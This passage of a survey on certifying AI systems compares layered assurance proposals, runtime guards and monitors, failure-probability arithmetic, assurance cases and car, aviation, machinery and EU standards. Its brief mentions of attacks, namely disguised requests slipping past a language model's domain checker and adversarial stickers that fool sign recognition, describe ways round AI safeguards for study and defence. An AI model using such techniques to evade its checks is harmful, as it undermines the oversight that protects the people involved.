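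The paper also contains a mistake that would matter in a real certificate. It gives four formulas for the probability that the robot is safe. One of them, which the paper presents as a minimum, gives 0.830, while an exact formula gives 0.826 for the same inputs. The supposed minimum is actually a maximum, because it omits a correction for the occasions when all three layers fail together. A regulator who used it would think the robot safer than it is. The chain rule is also exact but gives 0.857, so the assumed probabilities can't all describe the same robot. The chain rule itself is sound, and so is the simplest formula, which subtracts each layer's overall failure probability from 1 and gives a minimum of 0.77.

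Bensalem and colleagues mainly claim that a safe agent needs at least three layers because the necessary information becomes available at three different times. The request and the rules are available before the robot looks around. The robot learns the state of the corridor only by observing it, and nobody can check its movements until it moves. This is a convincing argument against relying on a single filter for the language model's output, but a less convincing proof that three layers are the minimum. If one component makes all the checks in turn, they count it as three layers with hidden boundaries, so it is hard to think of a design that would refute them. Their better argument is the practical one that an auditor can't examine a boundary the developer hasn't made visible.

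Bensalem and colleagues mostly leave security aside, but one result they cite suggests how much difference it could make. Language models failed to recognise 12% of requests outside their intended domain when people asked directly, and 71% when people disguised the request. The researchers expect a purpose-built checker to do better, but they assume in their figure for the operational layer that nobody is attacking it.

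The actual probabilities for these layers are also hard to estimate. Each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it, so testers can't treat the steps as independent trials. Layers that use the same language model may fail for the same reason, and if the developer replaces that model, testers have to estimate all the probabilities again. Bensalem and colleagues describe their formulas as a target for certification and say that nobody can use them to issue certificates yet.

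### Leaving the model until last

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, would reverse ARC's order. They write about vehicles, drones and robots that contain foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many image-recognition systems. Their proposal, the Foundation Model Assurance Stack, draws on discussions at a research seminar. It arranges the work by how well engineers can check something, whatever the model's capabilities, in four stages:

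1. Engineers start with tasks where they can define a correct result and check it independently, such as translating a program without changing what it does, or verifying a small component that blocks bad outputs.
2. They then check how the parts fit together. In the delivery vehicle, they might check that the position of each pedestrian, and the network's uncertainty about it, reach the braking program intact.
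3. Next comes the complete system in operation. A monitor watches the learned controller, and a simpler controller that engineers have verified takes over when the monitor finds that a safety condition no longer holds.
4. Only then do they try to verify the foundation models themselves, beginning with small ones in narrow domains.

Zheng and colleagues regard proofs about an unrestricted general-purpose model as a distant goal. They think people should be able to use a system without waiting for such proofs if engineers can establish its safety in another way.

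These stages describe a research programme that may take years, so a manufacturer couldn't use them as a series of approvals for one vehicle. Within a project, Zheng and colleagues want testing, proof and monitoring to form a "closed assurance loop". Engineers may discover from a failed test that a proof relies on a false assumption, and may use a proof to identify situations close to a safety limit that they should test. They also use test failures to decide when the monitor should intervene.

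Some evidence supports starting with what engineers can check. Researchers have proved safety properties of an emergency braking system with a learned controller by analysing the controller together with a mathematical model of the vehicle. The result depends on how well that model matches a real vehicle, but it describes how the brakes behave, which is closer to safety than a score for the controller alone.

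However, the model still makes errors while proofs about it are postponed. If the network leaves a pedestrian out of its description of the street, the car can hit the person even though the braking program follows its rules perfectly. Zheng and colleagues recognise this problem and give a similar example. In the two-layer rule, P(not G) is just as large whether engineers examine the network first or last. They still need to measure the network's misses early to learn how much the monitor and the simpler controller will have to catch. The staged path has no security stage.

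### Dimensions side by side

In other schemes, assessors judge several qualities of the same system separately instead of working in sequence from model to system. Specialists can assess these qualities at the same time.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) presents an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, which first appeared in German in 2021. The catalogue has six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Safety and security share a dimension, and functional safety is one of its risk areas. The assessment starts with a profile of the application's intended use and structure. In each dimension, assessors then work out how much protection is necessary, analyse the risks, set criteria and examine the developer's measures. Finally,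 they consider all the dimensions together.

Within each dimension, the catalogue sorts measures into those for the data, the AI component, the system around it, and operation. To assess the delivery vehicle's reliability, an assessor would look at the training images, the network, the braking program and the staff who monitor the fleet. The assessor would go through the same layers again for safety and for security. This takes more work than going through each layer once, but security specialists who check every layer are less likely to miss a security problem in the training data than those who look only at the finished vehicle.

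*Certification Scheme For Artificial Intelligence Based Systems* (Billeter, Brunner and colleagues, 2024) describes CertAInty, a Swiss project run by Zurich University of Applied Sciences and the company CertX. Its certification scheme has four dimensions: reliability, transparency, safety, and autonomy and control. The first version covered only transparency, with 29 objectives, and reliability, with 44. The researchers therefore covered reliability before safety, but they didn't make a reliability certificate a condition for a safety assessment.

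CertAInty has no separate dimension for security. It classes tests with adversarial images under reliability, so an attack with such images on the delivery vehicle's camera would come under reliability in this Swiss scheme but could come under safety and security in the German one. A stolen signing key has no obvious place in CertAInty's four dimensions.

Billeter and colleagues demonstrated two of the reliability objectives on a hypothetical system that recognises vehicles on construction sites. They used 12,963 public images and kept 5% of them for testing. The full set shows only 456 mobile cranes, so the test images should contain about 23. Even if the system found all of them, the test would show with 95% confidence only that it misses at most 1 in 8 cranes. The example helps explain the procedure, but a site manager would need many more crane images before relying on the result.

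Specialists who assess the dimensions in parallel don't have to wait for one another. But a customer may mistake a good result in one dimension for approval of the whole system. Under the first version of CertAInty, the delivery vehicle could do well on transparency and reliability before anyone had assessed how dangerous it would be outside a school.

The layers in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) are laws, standards, assessment procedures, assessment tools and certification, rather than parts of a system. The framework describes how governments, standards bodies and auditors divide the work of making and applying rules. It doesn't specify whether engineers should test the network or the vehicle first.

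### How the proposals compare

The papers on ARC, the assume-guarantee architecture and the Foundation Model Assurance Stack all argue for a position or a research programme, and none reports a field trial. ARC's care-home robot is a hypothetical example, and Bensalem and colleagues ran no experiments. Engineers have tested some of the tools that Zheng and colleagues want to combine, but those tests don't show that the combination works. The Fraunhofer catalogue is the most ready to use because it gives auditors a complete procedure. CertAInty had only a partial demonstration in 2024.

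Although the proposals use different layers, all three require someone to establish where the system will work before anyone can measure whether it works well enough. ARC's model tests depend on the robot's future site, the Fraunhofer assessment begins with the intended use, and CertAInty bases its reliability tests on the operational design domain.

| Proposal | What comes first | Where security sits | Does a failure block the next step? | Who certifies or assesses | Has anyone tried it? |
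|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Model tests matched to the planned site | Outside the three layers, possibly in parallel | Yes for the model tests and some minimum scores; other low scores can lead to a restricted permit | A laboratory or benchmark consortium, then an independent body, then the site operator | No field trial |
| Assume-guarantee architecture | A check of the agent's plan against the request and rules | Mostly set aside, apart from checking that the user is authorised | Yes, the agent must stop, restrict its plan or make a new one | Separate certification of each layer, with no certifier named | No, position paper with illustrative numbers |
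| Foundation Model Assurance Stack | Tasks with a result that engineers can check independently | No separate stage | No formal barrier; later research builds on earlier research | No certifier named | Some tools, but not the whole stack |
| Fraunhofer catalogue | A profile of the application and its intended use | In the same dimension as safety | No fixed order between dimensions | Auditors, or developers assessing their own work | Available since 2021; extent of use unclear |
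| CertAInty | The operational design domain, for reliability | Adversarial attacks come under reliability | No fixed order between dimensions | Intended for certifiers and regulators | Partial demonstration on a hypothetical system |

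## Should the AI model be certified at all, or only the system around it?

Under ARC, a laboratory tests the AI model first, while Zheng and colleagues would leave proofs about the model until last. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can assure a large learned model to the standard a safety-critical system needs. They would add a guard to check or override the delivery vehicle's network, so that the vehicle is safe even when the network is wrong.

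### Two views of the model

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the people who build and assess a critical system need to understand almost completely how it works, what its hazards are, how the design deals with them, and why anyone should believe the engineers got this right. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the *dependability perspective*, using "dependability" in its classical sense and applying it to the whole system. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, so the safety argument should rely on the network as little as possible.

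The opposite view, which they call the *trustworthiness perspective*, is that careful training, analysis, testing and restrictions can justify some confidence in the network itself. Many safety arguments fall between the two views, depending on how much they rely on the network's quality.

Tests of a system also justify more confidence when assessors understand it. Littlewood and Strigini showed that, for an unfamiliar system, 1,000 hours without a failure justify only even odds on another 1,000. Bloomfield and Rushby say that if assessors already have strong reasons to think the system contains no dangerous faults, the same test result makes another 10,000 hours without failure likely. They suspect that learned components don't qualify for this tenfold increase.

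Suppose a certification scheme first tests the vehicle's network and allows it to miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000. From the trustworthiness perspective, the certificate is part of the case for the vehicle's safety, and work should stop if the network fails the test. From the dependability perspective, the certificate is not evidence of the vehicle's safety, because the vehicle has to be safe whatever the network does. The test is still useful for estimating how often the guard will have to make an emergency stop. If each vehicle encounters two pedestrians an hour and works ten hours a day, a fleet of 1,000 vehicles would need about two emergency stops a day in total. With a network 100 times worse, the fleet would need about 200.

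In their 2025 position paper, Bloomfield and Rushby ask policy makers to encourage or require external monitoring and fail-safe mechanisms, particularly in high-risk uses.

### A guard for the delivery vehicle

The simplest guard is a radar connected to the brakes. Suppose the vehicle travels at 30 kilometres per hour (8.33 metres per second), takes 0.2 seconds to react and slows by 6 metres per second every second. It stops within

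8.33 × 0.2 + 8.33² / (2 × 6) ≈ 7.5 metres

so the guard could brake whenever the radar reports something in the vehicle's path less than 9 metres away. The program doesn't need to know whether the object is a person or a dustbin. Engineers can write its requirements down, trace them to the code and verify it by the methods they use for an autopilot.

This guard covers only one hazard, and only if there is room to stop. It can't prevent a collision with a child who steps out 4 metres ahead. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an American study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, and forward collisions account for only some of these. Higher speeds also cause more unnecessary braking. At 50 kilometres per hour the same calculation gives 19 metres, and the vehicle would brake for many things that it could have steered around. One remedy is to have several guards, each for a narrow set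 of conditions, with a selector that chooses between them. Another is to simplify the vehicle's task. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a driverless shuttle bus could have its own track, where it wouldn't need sophisticated perception.

A more capable guard would check every planned manoeuvre against the positions of everyone nearby. Engineers can verify such a guard thoroughly, but it gets those positions from the network. If the network misses a pedestrian, the guard treats the road as empty and approves the manoeuvre.

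Engineers could give the guard its own camera and a second network, but the two networks would sometimes disagree, and nobody could tell which was right. Braking at every disagreement would cause many false alarms, and merging the two outputs creates other problems. In March 2018, for example, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software that combined the sensor data kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, so it never correctly predicted her path.

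Nuclear plants often have layers of protection, known as *defence in depth*. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a shutdown system stops it. Only the shutdown system has to guarantee safety, but the limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are expensive and disruptive. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a car built the same way. Its main network classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A second learned system treats the object as a possible hazard and changes lanes early, so the emergency guard doesn't have to brake hard. Nobody has to prove that the second system is safe, only that it makes emergency stops acceptably rare.

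### Why engineers can't multiply the failure rates

Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to multiply two networks' failure rates to estimate how often both will fail together, because some situations are hard for any system to interpret. If each network misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000, multiplying would suggest that both will miss the same person only once in 100 million encounters.

Suppose 1% of encounters take place in fog, where each network misses 1 pedestrian in 100, and neither network misses anyone in clear weather. Each still has an overall miss rate of

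0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000

Even if the networks fail independently of each other within the fog, both miss the same person in

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶

of encounters. That is once in a million, 100 times as often as the multiplication suggested.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula:

P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

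Here pA and pB are the overall failure probabilities of systems A and B, and θA and θB are their chances of failing on a particular input. The covariance, Cov, measures how much those chances rise and fall together. In the fog example it is 99 times as large as the product of pA and pB. Measuring it for real networks seems as hard as testing the pair as a single system, which would take about 300 million encounters without a joint miss to support a joint failure probability of 1 in 100 million.

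### A guard that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way round the problem for a guard so simple that it might contain no dangerous fault. They proposed giving such a guard a probability of being imperfect instead of a failure rate. A *perfect* guard, in their sense, would never fail dangerously however long it ran. The work grew out of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for a believable claim that it is free of faults, so its target was to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The backup, the kind of guard they had in mind, is hard-wired and much simpler.

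For the vehicle to hit someone whom the network missed, the guard must fail too, which means it isn't perfect. Nobody knows how often an imperfect guard would fail, so Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it fails every time the network does. This gives

P(both fail) ≤ P(network fails) × P(guard is imperfect)

Multiplying is valid here because whether the guard has a fault doesn't depend on what happens in a particular encounter. For example, fog that makes the network miss someone can't also put a fault in the guard's program.

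If the network misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 and an assessor puts the chance that the guard is imperfect at 1 in 100, both fail together at most once in a million encounters. Littlewood and Rushby then add a probability, C, for causes that would defeat both systems, such as a mistake in the requirements both share. They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, in line with a limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for such causes. The table adds C to the product of the first two probabilities.

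| Case | Network misses | Chance that the guard is imperfect | Common causes (C) | Both fail, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| Network 10 times better | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 99,000 |
| Network 10 times worse | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| More doubt about the guard | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
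| Common causes 10 times rarer | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

With a good guard in place, making the network ten times better hardly changes the result, while a tenfold reduction in common causes improves it more than fivefold. Certifiers who focused mostly on the model would therefore be working on the wrong part of this vehicle.

The radar doesn't quite fit the definition of perfection, though. A program can follow the rule "brake if the radar reports something within 9 metres" without fault and still hit a person whom the radar didn't register. Littlewood and Rushby treat the match between a sensor signal and the real danger as a matter of reliability, because it varies from one occasion to the next. Suppose the radar fails to register one in five of the people whom the network misses. This adds

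10⁻⁴ × 0.2 = 2 × 10⁻⁵

which is nearly twice the total for the starting point. Engineers can't get the one in five from the radar's ordinary failure rate, since the people whom the network misses may also be hard for radar to detect. They have to test the two together on difficult cases.

Assessors may also be unsure of their own numbers. In *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) consider an assessor who is 95% confident that the main system fails less than once in 100,000 demands, and 95% confident that the chance of the guard being imperfect is below 1 in 100. Multiplying the two limits gives 1 in 10 million, but the assessor's average estimate of the failure probability could be as high as 1 in 20. This is because the two 5% doubts might coincide, and then the main system might always fail and the guard might be certain to be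 faulty. If the assessor can rule out anything worse than 1 in 1,000 for the main system and 1 in 10 for the guard, the estimate falls below 1 in 100,000. Dependability testing of the network is therefore still necessary, because it helps to rule out the worst values.

To support a claim that a guard is perfect, engineers can write a formal specification, prove that the program meets it, and then test the program without seeing a failure. A single dangerous failure in these final tests refutes the claim, and the engineers have to replace the guard. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to guards that are only "quasi-perfect". Neither version helps much when the guard is a large neural network, because nobody can credibly claim that such a network is free of faults.

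### A list of the network's mistakes

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center have built a different kind of guard, which stores the correct answer for every input that a network gets wrong. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) applied it to simplified versions of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. ACAS X takes its advice from a table that needs at least 4 gibibytes of memory, while a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes. Neural networks can compress the table, but they sometimes give wrong advice, which could steer one aircraft towards another.

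The researchers used two systems, one with 40 small networks that advises turns and one with nine that advises climbs and descents. They trained the networks on the tables and ran them on every entry, about 2.2 million for turns and 36.5 million for climbs and descents. Wherever a network's answer differed from its table's, they put the table's answer in a list. In operation, the program checks the list for the current situation and uses the network only if the situation isn't there.

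The networks were right for 99.65% of the entries for turns and 97.77% of those for climbs and descents, so the lists of corrections hold roughly 7,500 and 810,000 items. With these lists, both systems match their tables on every entry. They take up 4.8 and 223 mebibytes and answer in less than a ten-thousandth of a second on a desktop computer, while ACAS X needs only about one answer a second.

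Christensen and colleagues argue that this design meets several of the objectives in EASA's concept paper on machine learning, including verification against requirements. The network's quality doesn't matter for this purpose, because a poor network only needs a longer list. This supports the view that safety can come from the system around a model, although the comparison with EASA's objectives is the researchers' own, not EASA's.

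The guarantee assumes that the table is right and covers only the situations listed in it. The program rounds everything in between to the nearest entry. The simplified system for turns fixes both aircraft at a single speed, and the researchers estimate that each part of the full version would have over 20,000 times as many entries. The 4 gibibytes are for the real ACAS X, not the simplified tables, so the saving in memory is less impressive than it looks. Storing one byte of advice for each entry in the simplified tables would take about 2 mebibytes for turns and 35 for climbs and descents, less than the systems the researchers built. They expect a more compact format to shrink the larger system to about 20 mebibytes.

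The method can't work for the delivery vehicle, because nobody has a table of correct answers for camera images. Even a picture of 10 by 10 pixels in 256 shades of grey has about 10²⁴¹ possible versions.

### What guards cost, and where they don't exist

A guard can cause accidents too. Suppose each vehicle's guard brakes for no reason once in 100 hours, and one false stop in 1,000 leads to a rear-end collision. The fleet of a thousand vehicles would have 100 false stops a day and a rear-end collision every ten days. A network at its limit would miss about two people a day. If one in ten couldn't get out of the way, the vehicles would hit someone every five days without a guard. The guard is therefore probably worth having. With ten times as many false stops, it would cause a collision every day, and the decision would be much harder.

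Littlewood and Rushby describe two incidents that show how difficult this balance is. In 1997 an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled and rolled violently. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as faulty data and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' displays as they tried to recover. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms. In their view, a better monitor would have checked how the fuel was spread between the tanks and revealed the problem much earlier.

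Some systems have no simple guard. A program that answers customers' letters has no simple measurement to check, such as the distance to the nearest object, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that checking it will probably require more AI. They see better prospects where AI produces a plan or software, because a conventional tool can sometimes check the result regardless of how the AI produced it.

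The trustworthiness perspective has had successes, mainly with small networks. Researchers used the tool Reluplex to prove ten properties of early collision-avoidance networks. But the computation grows exponentially with network size, and a later comparison found no tool that was both complete and able to handle large networks. A pedestrian detector couldn't be proved correct even with a much faster computer, because there is no formal specification for it.

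For less demanding levels of assurance, the two approaches can be combined. Christensen and colleagues cite studies in which conventional aviation methods could be applied to learned components up to level C for selected uses, such as recognising runway signs. Littlewood and Rushby discuss aviation guidelines suggesting that a level A system can consist of a level C main system and a level A monitor. A manufacturer could then assess the learned component to level C and the monitor to level A, provided that a simple monitor can detect the danger.

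### Keeping a record of doubts

Whether assessors rely on the network or on a guard, they need a record of the reasons they might be wrong. Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing assurance cases, makes these reasons part of the case. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes the parts of such a case as claims, arguments, evidence and *side claims*, which justify individual steps of the argument. If engineers split the claim "the vehicle brakes for pedestrians" into one claim for day and one for night, a side claim must state that the two cover all operating hours. A reviewer might object that neither claim was tested at dusk.

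That objection is a defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes *rebutting* defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from *undercutting* defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the support for it. Suppose the claim is that the radar guard brakes for anyone within 9 metres. A recording of the guard failing to brake for a cyclist within that distance would rebut it. Discovering that every test dummy had a metal frame would undercut it, because metal reflects radar well, so the tests wouldn't show whether the guard brakes for real people.

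Engineers then look for evidence that refutes the defeater. If they can't find any, they must change the design or the argument, or openly accept the defeater as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that under Assurance 2.0, a case is incomplete and its top claim unsupported until they have dealt with every defeater in one of these ways. They also look for defeaters deliberately. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes using counter-cases, which argue against the claim, to reduce confirmation bias. Such bias is a risk because the people who write a safety case usually want the vehicle approved.

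A certificate for the network could serve as evidence in such a case, with its own defeaters. For example, the test images might show wider streets than those the vehicle will use, or the manufacturer might have retrained the network since the test. The network's developer can obtain the certificate early, but the vehicle's assessors can't judge how strongly it supports the case until they know the streets and the guard.

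A long list of defeaters can also mislead, since engineers can fill it with objections that are easy to answer. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording the rationale, assumptions and severity of each defeater, especially when someone dismisses it. For example, engineers might dismiss a worry about snow because the vehicle doesn't run in winter. If the card records that assumption, reviewers will know to reopen the question when the manufacturer applies to run the vehicle all year.

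Chen and colleagues, who include an engineer at the self-driving company Wayve, point out that Assurance 2.0 has no standard way of breaking down claims, which makes it hard to tell whether a case covers every relevant danger. People also have to do most of the upkeep by hand. They propose templates with questions about people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and the environment for each phase of development. They tried these on a vehicle with end-to-end AI, in which a learned system turns sensor data directly into driving decisions. The templates should help engineers find more defeaters, but can't show that they have found them all.

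## What order do current rules for cars, aircraft, machinery and the EU market set?

Under the main rules for these products, engineers first identify what could go wrong, then work out what the AI component must achieve, and the process ends with a decision on the whole product. Security work mostly runs alongside, often under a separate standard. None of the rules requires dependability tests, security tests and a safety certificate in that order. The rules differ more in who makes the final decision than in the order of work, and many of their provisions on AI are still drafts or don't apply yet.

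### Cars

If the delivery vehicle fails to brake for a pedestrian, the standard that deals with the problem depends on the cause:

- A chip in the brake controller has broken. ISO 26262 covers faults like this.
- Every part works as designed, but low sun blinds the camera. ISO 21448 covers these limits of the design.
- The training images included no wheelchair users. ISO/PAS 8800 covers weaknesses in the learned component.
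- Someone has installed a forged update. ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise without a fault, including those from foreseeable misuse. Engineers describe what the vehicle should do and where, identify the hazards, and decide how much risk is acceptable. They then look for *triggering conditions*, such as low sun, that could lead to harm. If the risk is too high, they change the design or restrict its use, for example by keeping the vehicle off west-facing streets at sunset. Next they test the dangerous situations they know about and search for others. If they find a new one, they return to the analysis. The last step is to decide whether to release the vehicle.

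The company has to justify its own limit on risk. *State of the Art Risk Assessment and Certification for AI*, by Hussain, Caritey and Barbosa, describes one approach, which is used for railways. A new system must be at least as safe overall as an accepted one, so safety engineers can concentrate on the differences. For an innovative system, they have to justify everything from the beginning, and a driverless vehicle would presumably count as innovative.

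Searching for unknown situations is harder than testing known ones, because nobody can list what is missing. Statisticians can still estimate how common unseen situations are, with a method named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Suppose testers sort 30,000 encounters by type and find 15 types that occurred exactly once. The chance that the next encounter is of a type they have never seen is about

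15 / 30,000 = 1 in 2,000

The network may handle most new types well. But if it missed everyone in them, its miss rate would be at least five times the limit of 1 in 10,000.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds steps for the AI component. The vehicle's hazard analysis comes first and sets the component's safety requirements. Engineers turn these into requirements for the training data and the network, then collect the data, train and test the network, and write an argument that the component is safe enough. They also plan how to monitor it in use. A limit of 1 missed pedestrian in 10,000 would therefore influence which streets they photograph for the training data.

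Leaving this work until late in a project is expensive, according to Embedded Computing's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026), a blog post by an engineer who works on car-chip safety. Manufacturers are already designing the basic structure of vehicles they will launch in 2027 and 2028. Teams that wait until they write the software may have to fit a safety argument to a design that can't support it. According to the post, the standard also requires engineers to show that the vehicle stays within its operational design domain while it runs.

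The missing low-level requirements are a larger problem for ISO 26262 than the unpredictability of neural networks, to which the post attributes the standard's shortcomings. A network with fixed parameters is repeatable, as Flaherty notes in *Getting to trust AI*.

The boundary with security can also be awkward. Flaherty reports on researchers who put cheap, multicoloured stickers on traffic signs and tested the sign-recognition systems of best-selling car brands. Some cars missed real signs or reported signs that weren't there. Many of these systems remember where they saw a sign, which makes it harder to hide one but much easier to plant a fake stop sign. If a torn advertisement had the same effect, safety engineers would treat it as a triggering condition under ISO 21448. A deliberate sticker is the security team's responsibility, even though the camera image might be much the same. A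 company whose safety and security teams work separately could miss the problem or solve it twice.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 for vehicles and other products that operate without a human driver, requires a safety case covering the whole system. It provides long lists of topics to address, including the operational design domain, machine learning, maintenance and the behaviour of other road users. It doesn't prescribe a sequence of tests or set an acceptable miss rate. The developer must have the case independently assessed, and must choose measurements that would reveal after release that a claim was wrong. For the delivery vehicle, one such measurement might be how often the radar guard has to brake. The case must address security, but UL 4600 leaves the methods to other standards.

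All these documents are published, and following them is voluntary unless a law or a customer requires it. ISO/PAS 8800 is also provisional, which means ISO reviews it within three years and must eventually replace or withdraw it. Legal approval is separate from following these documents. In the EU an authority approves each type of vehicle, while in the United States manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards.

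### Aircraft

EASA has published the most detailed order for machine learning. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) summarises the agency's 2024 concept paper, which covers AI that assists a person (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with one (Level 2). Applicants first describe the use, then assess its safety and security. They develop the learned component in a *W-shaped process*. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, down from requirements to code and back up through testing. The W has an extra dip because applicants verify the trained model before building it into the aircraft's software.

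The warning system in Pai's example, which looks for "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis, might go through these steps:

1. Engineers derive requirements for the sign detector from the aircraft's safety assessment, such as Pai's limit of one missed image in ten.
2. They collect images and check that there are enough of them, that the labels are right, and that the airports and weather are representative.
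3. They train the network and verify both the training process and the result, using images the network hasn't seen.
4. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, which has less memory and speed, and check that it still behaves like the trained version.
5. They check again that the data were complete and independent, and that the detector meets the requirements from step 1.

This is a real sequence of stages, but almost all of it is dependability testing. The safety assessment comes before it, and the aircraft's approval comes after.

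The hardware can make step 4 difficult. Flaherty describes a graphics processor, the type of chip that usually runs neural networks, with 650 kilobytes of built-in code that its maker keeps secret. This code controls power management and other functions, so an aircraft manufacturer can't predict how the chip will react to heat or cold without the maker's help. Chip makers also replace their designs about every 18 months, before anyone has much experience with them. Flaherty reports advice to instead use programmable chips, whose code engineers can inspect.

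EASA's concept paper is guidance, not law. The agency commissioned a research project, MLEAP, on whether training data are representative and whether a model will work on new data. EASA planned to use the project's final report in rulemaking task RMT.0742, and in November 2025 opened a first set of proposed rules for public comment. Those proposals don't bind manufacturers until EASA adopts them.

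The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance proposes an incremental approach that starts with lower-risk uses to gain experience. It distinguishes models that have finished learning from those that keep learning in service. Flaherty describes a related framework for technology that the FAA itself uses, such as air traffic control tools. Staff first assess the risks and decide how much certification a tool needs, then compile the evidence, and finally seek approval. The first trial concerns software that helps controllers choose which runways to use, and a person still makes the decision. The framework provides a checklist for the process, but engineers have to supply the tests of the model.

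Starting with low-risk uses is sensible, but it may not produce enough evidence for high-risk ones. If a runway adviser works for 100,000 hours without a serious mistake, that record supports a claim of at most about 3 serious mistakes per 100,000 hours. The limit for a catastrophic failure condition is 30,000 times lower, and the record wouldn't apply to a different network anyway. The main benefit of starting with low-risk uses is that regulators learn how to review the evidence.

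The European body EUROCAE and the US body SAE International are also preparing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, through a committee that has worked on AI in aviation since 2019. The standard will set out how to develop and verify a learned component within the existing process for aircraft systems. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development. The target for publication has slipped from 31 December 2025 to June 2026, in slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), and now to 31 December 2026, on the working group's page. EASA and the FAA would still have to accept the published standard before manufacturers could rely on it as they rely on DO-178C.

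The committee is treating security separately. EUROCAE lists draft reports on information security for AI-based systems and on human factors, both also due by 31 December 2026. A study of the standard's gaps in covering reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, is due in June 2027, so the first edition probably won't cover that method fully.

### Machinery and industrial control

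For factories, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) helps engineers decide whether they can use AI in a safety function. They classify the system by what the AI does and by how well existing safety methods apply to it.

Suppose a factory robot must slow down when a worker approaches. If a neural network processes the camera images and slows the robot, the AI makes decisions within the safety function, which is the most demanding type of use. If the network only controls how the robot picks parts, and a separate light barrier stops the robot, the AI may have no influence on safety, provided engineers can show that the two are properly separated. Systems that engineers used AI to develop, and systems that affect safety only indirectly, fall between these two cases.

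The other classification has three classes. In Class I, engineers can apply existing functional safety standards to the AI. In Class II, those standards don't fully fit, but engineers can find other methods that provide the necessary evidence. In Class III, no known set of methods is sufficient, so engineers need a guard or a different design. A small network with few inputs might be in Class II, while a large image-recognition network could easily be in Class III. This classification comes before the dependability tests because it shows whether tests could provide enough evidence.

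TR 5469 is a technical report and sets no requirements. The ISO/IEC 22440 series, which was still in preparation in 2025, is meant to provide them, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Neither replaces IEC 61508, which governs the conventional parts of the system.

The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a British guide to be used alongside IEC 61508, sets no order for AI assurance. It recommends considering its ten "pillars", which include hazard analysis, data, verification, security and human factors, together for both the components and the system. The guide also says that engineers have no generally agreed norms yet for using AI safely. Where no suitable standard exists, a company in Britain can justify its system from first principles.

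From January 2027, a new EU Machinery Regulation replaces the older directive. It requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks first, then design the machine according to the results. The regulation treats some security requirements as part of safety. For example, a control system must withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. Other laws would cover the theft of customer data from the same machine.

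A notified body must assess safety functions that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". The term clearly covers a robot that keeps learning in the factory, but it is less clear whether it covers a network that stopped learning before the manufacturer sold the robot. If it does not, an outside body might never examine that network.

### The AI Act's routes to market

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for *high-risk* systems, which fall into two groups. An AI system usually belongs to the first group if it is a safety component of a product that requires third-party assessment under the product laws listed in Annex I. The second group covers systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, biometrics and critical infrastructure.

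The Act sets one clear order for testing. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must test it before sale against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. This prevents the provider from setting the thresholds after seeing the results, but the provider still chooses them, which Levy and Perl object to.

After testing, the provider completes a conformity assessment, signs a declaration that the system complies, adds the CE mark and may then sell it. The person who carries out the assessment depends on the type of system:

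| Type of system | Example | Who assesses it |
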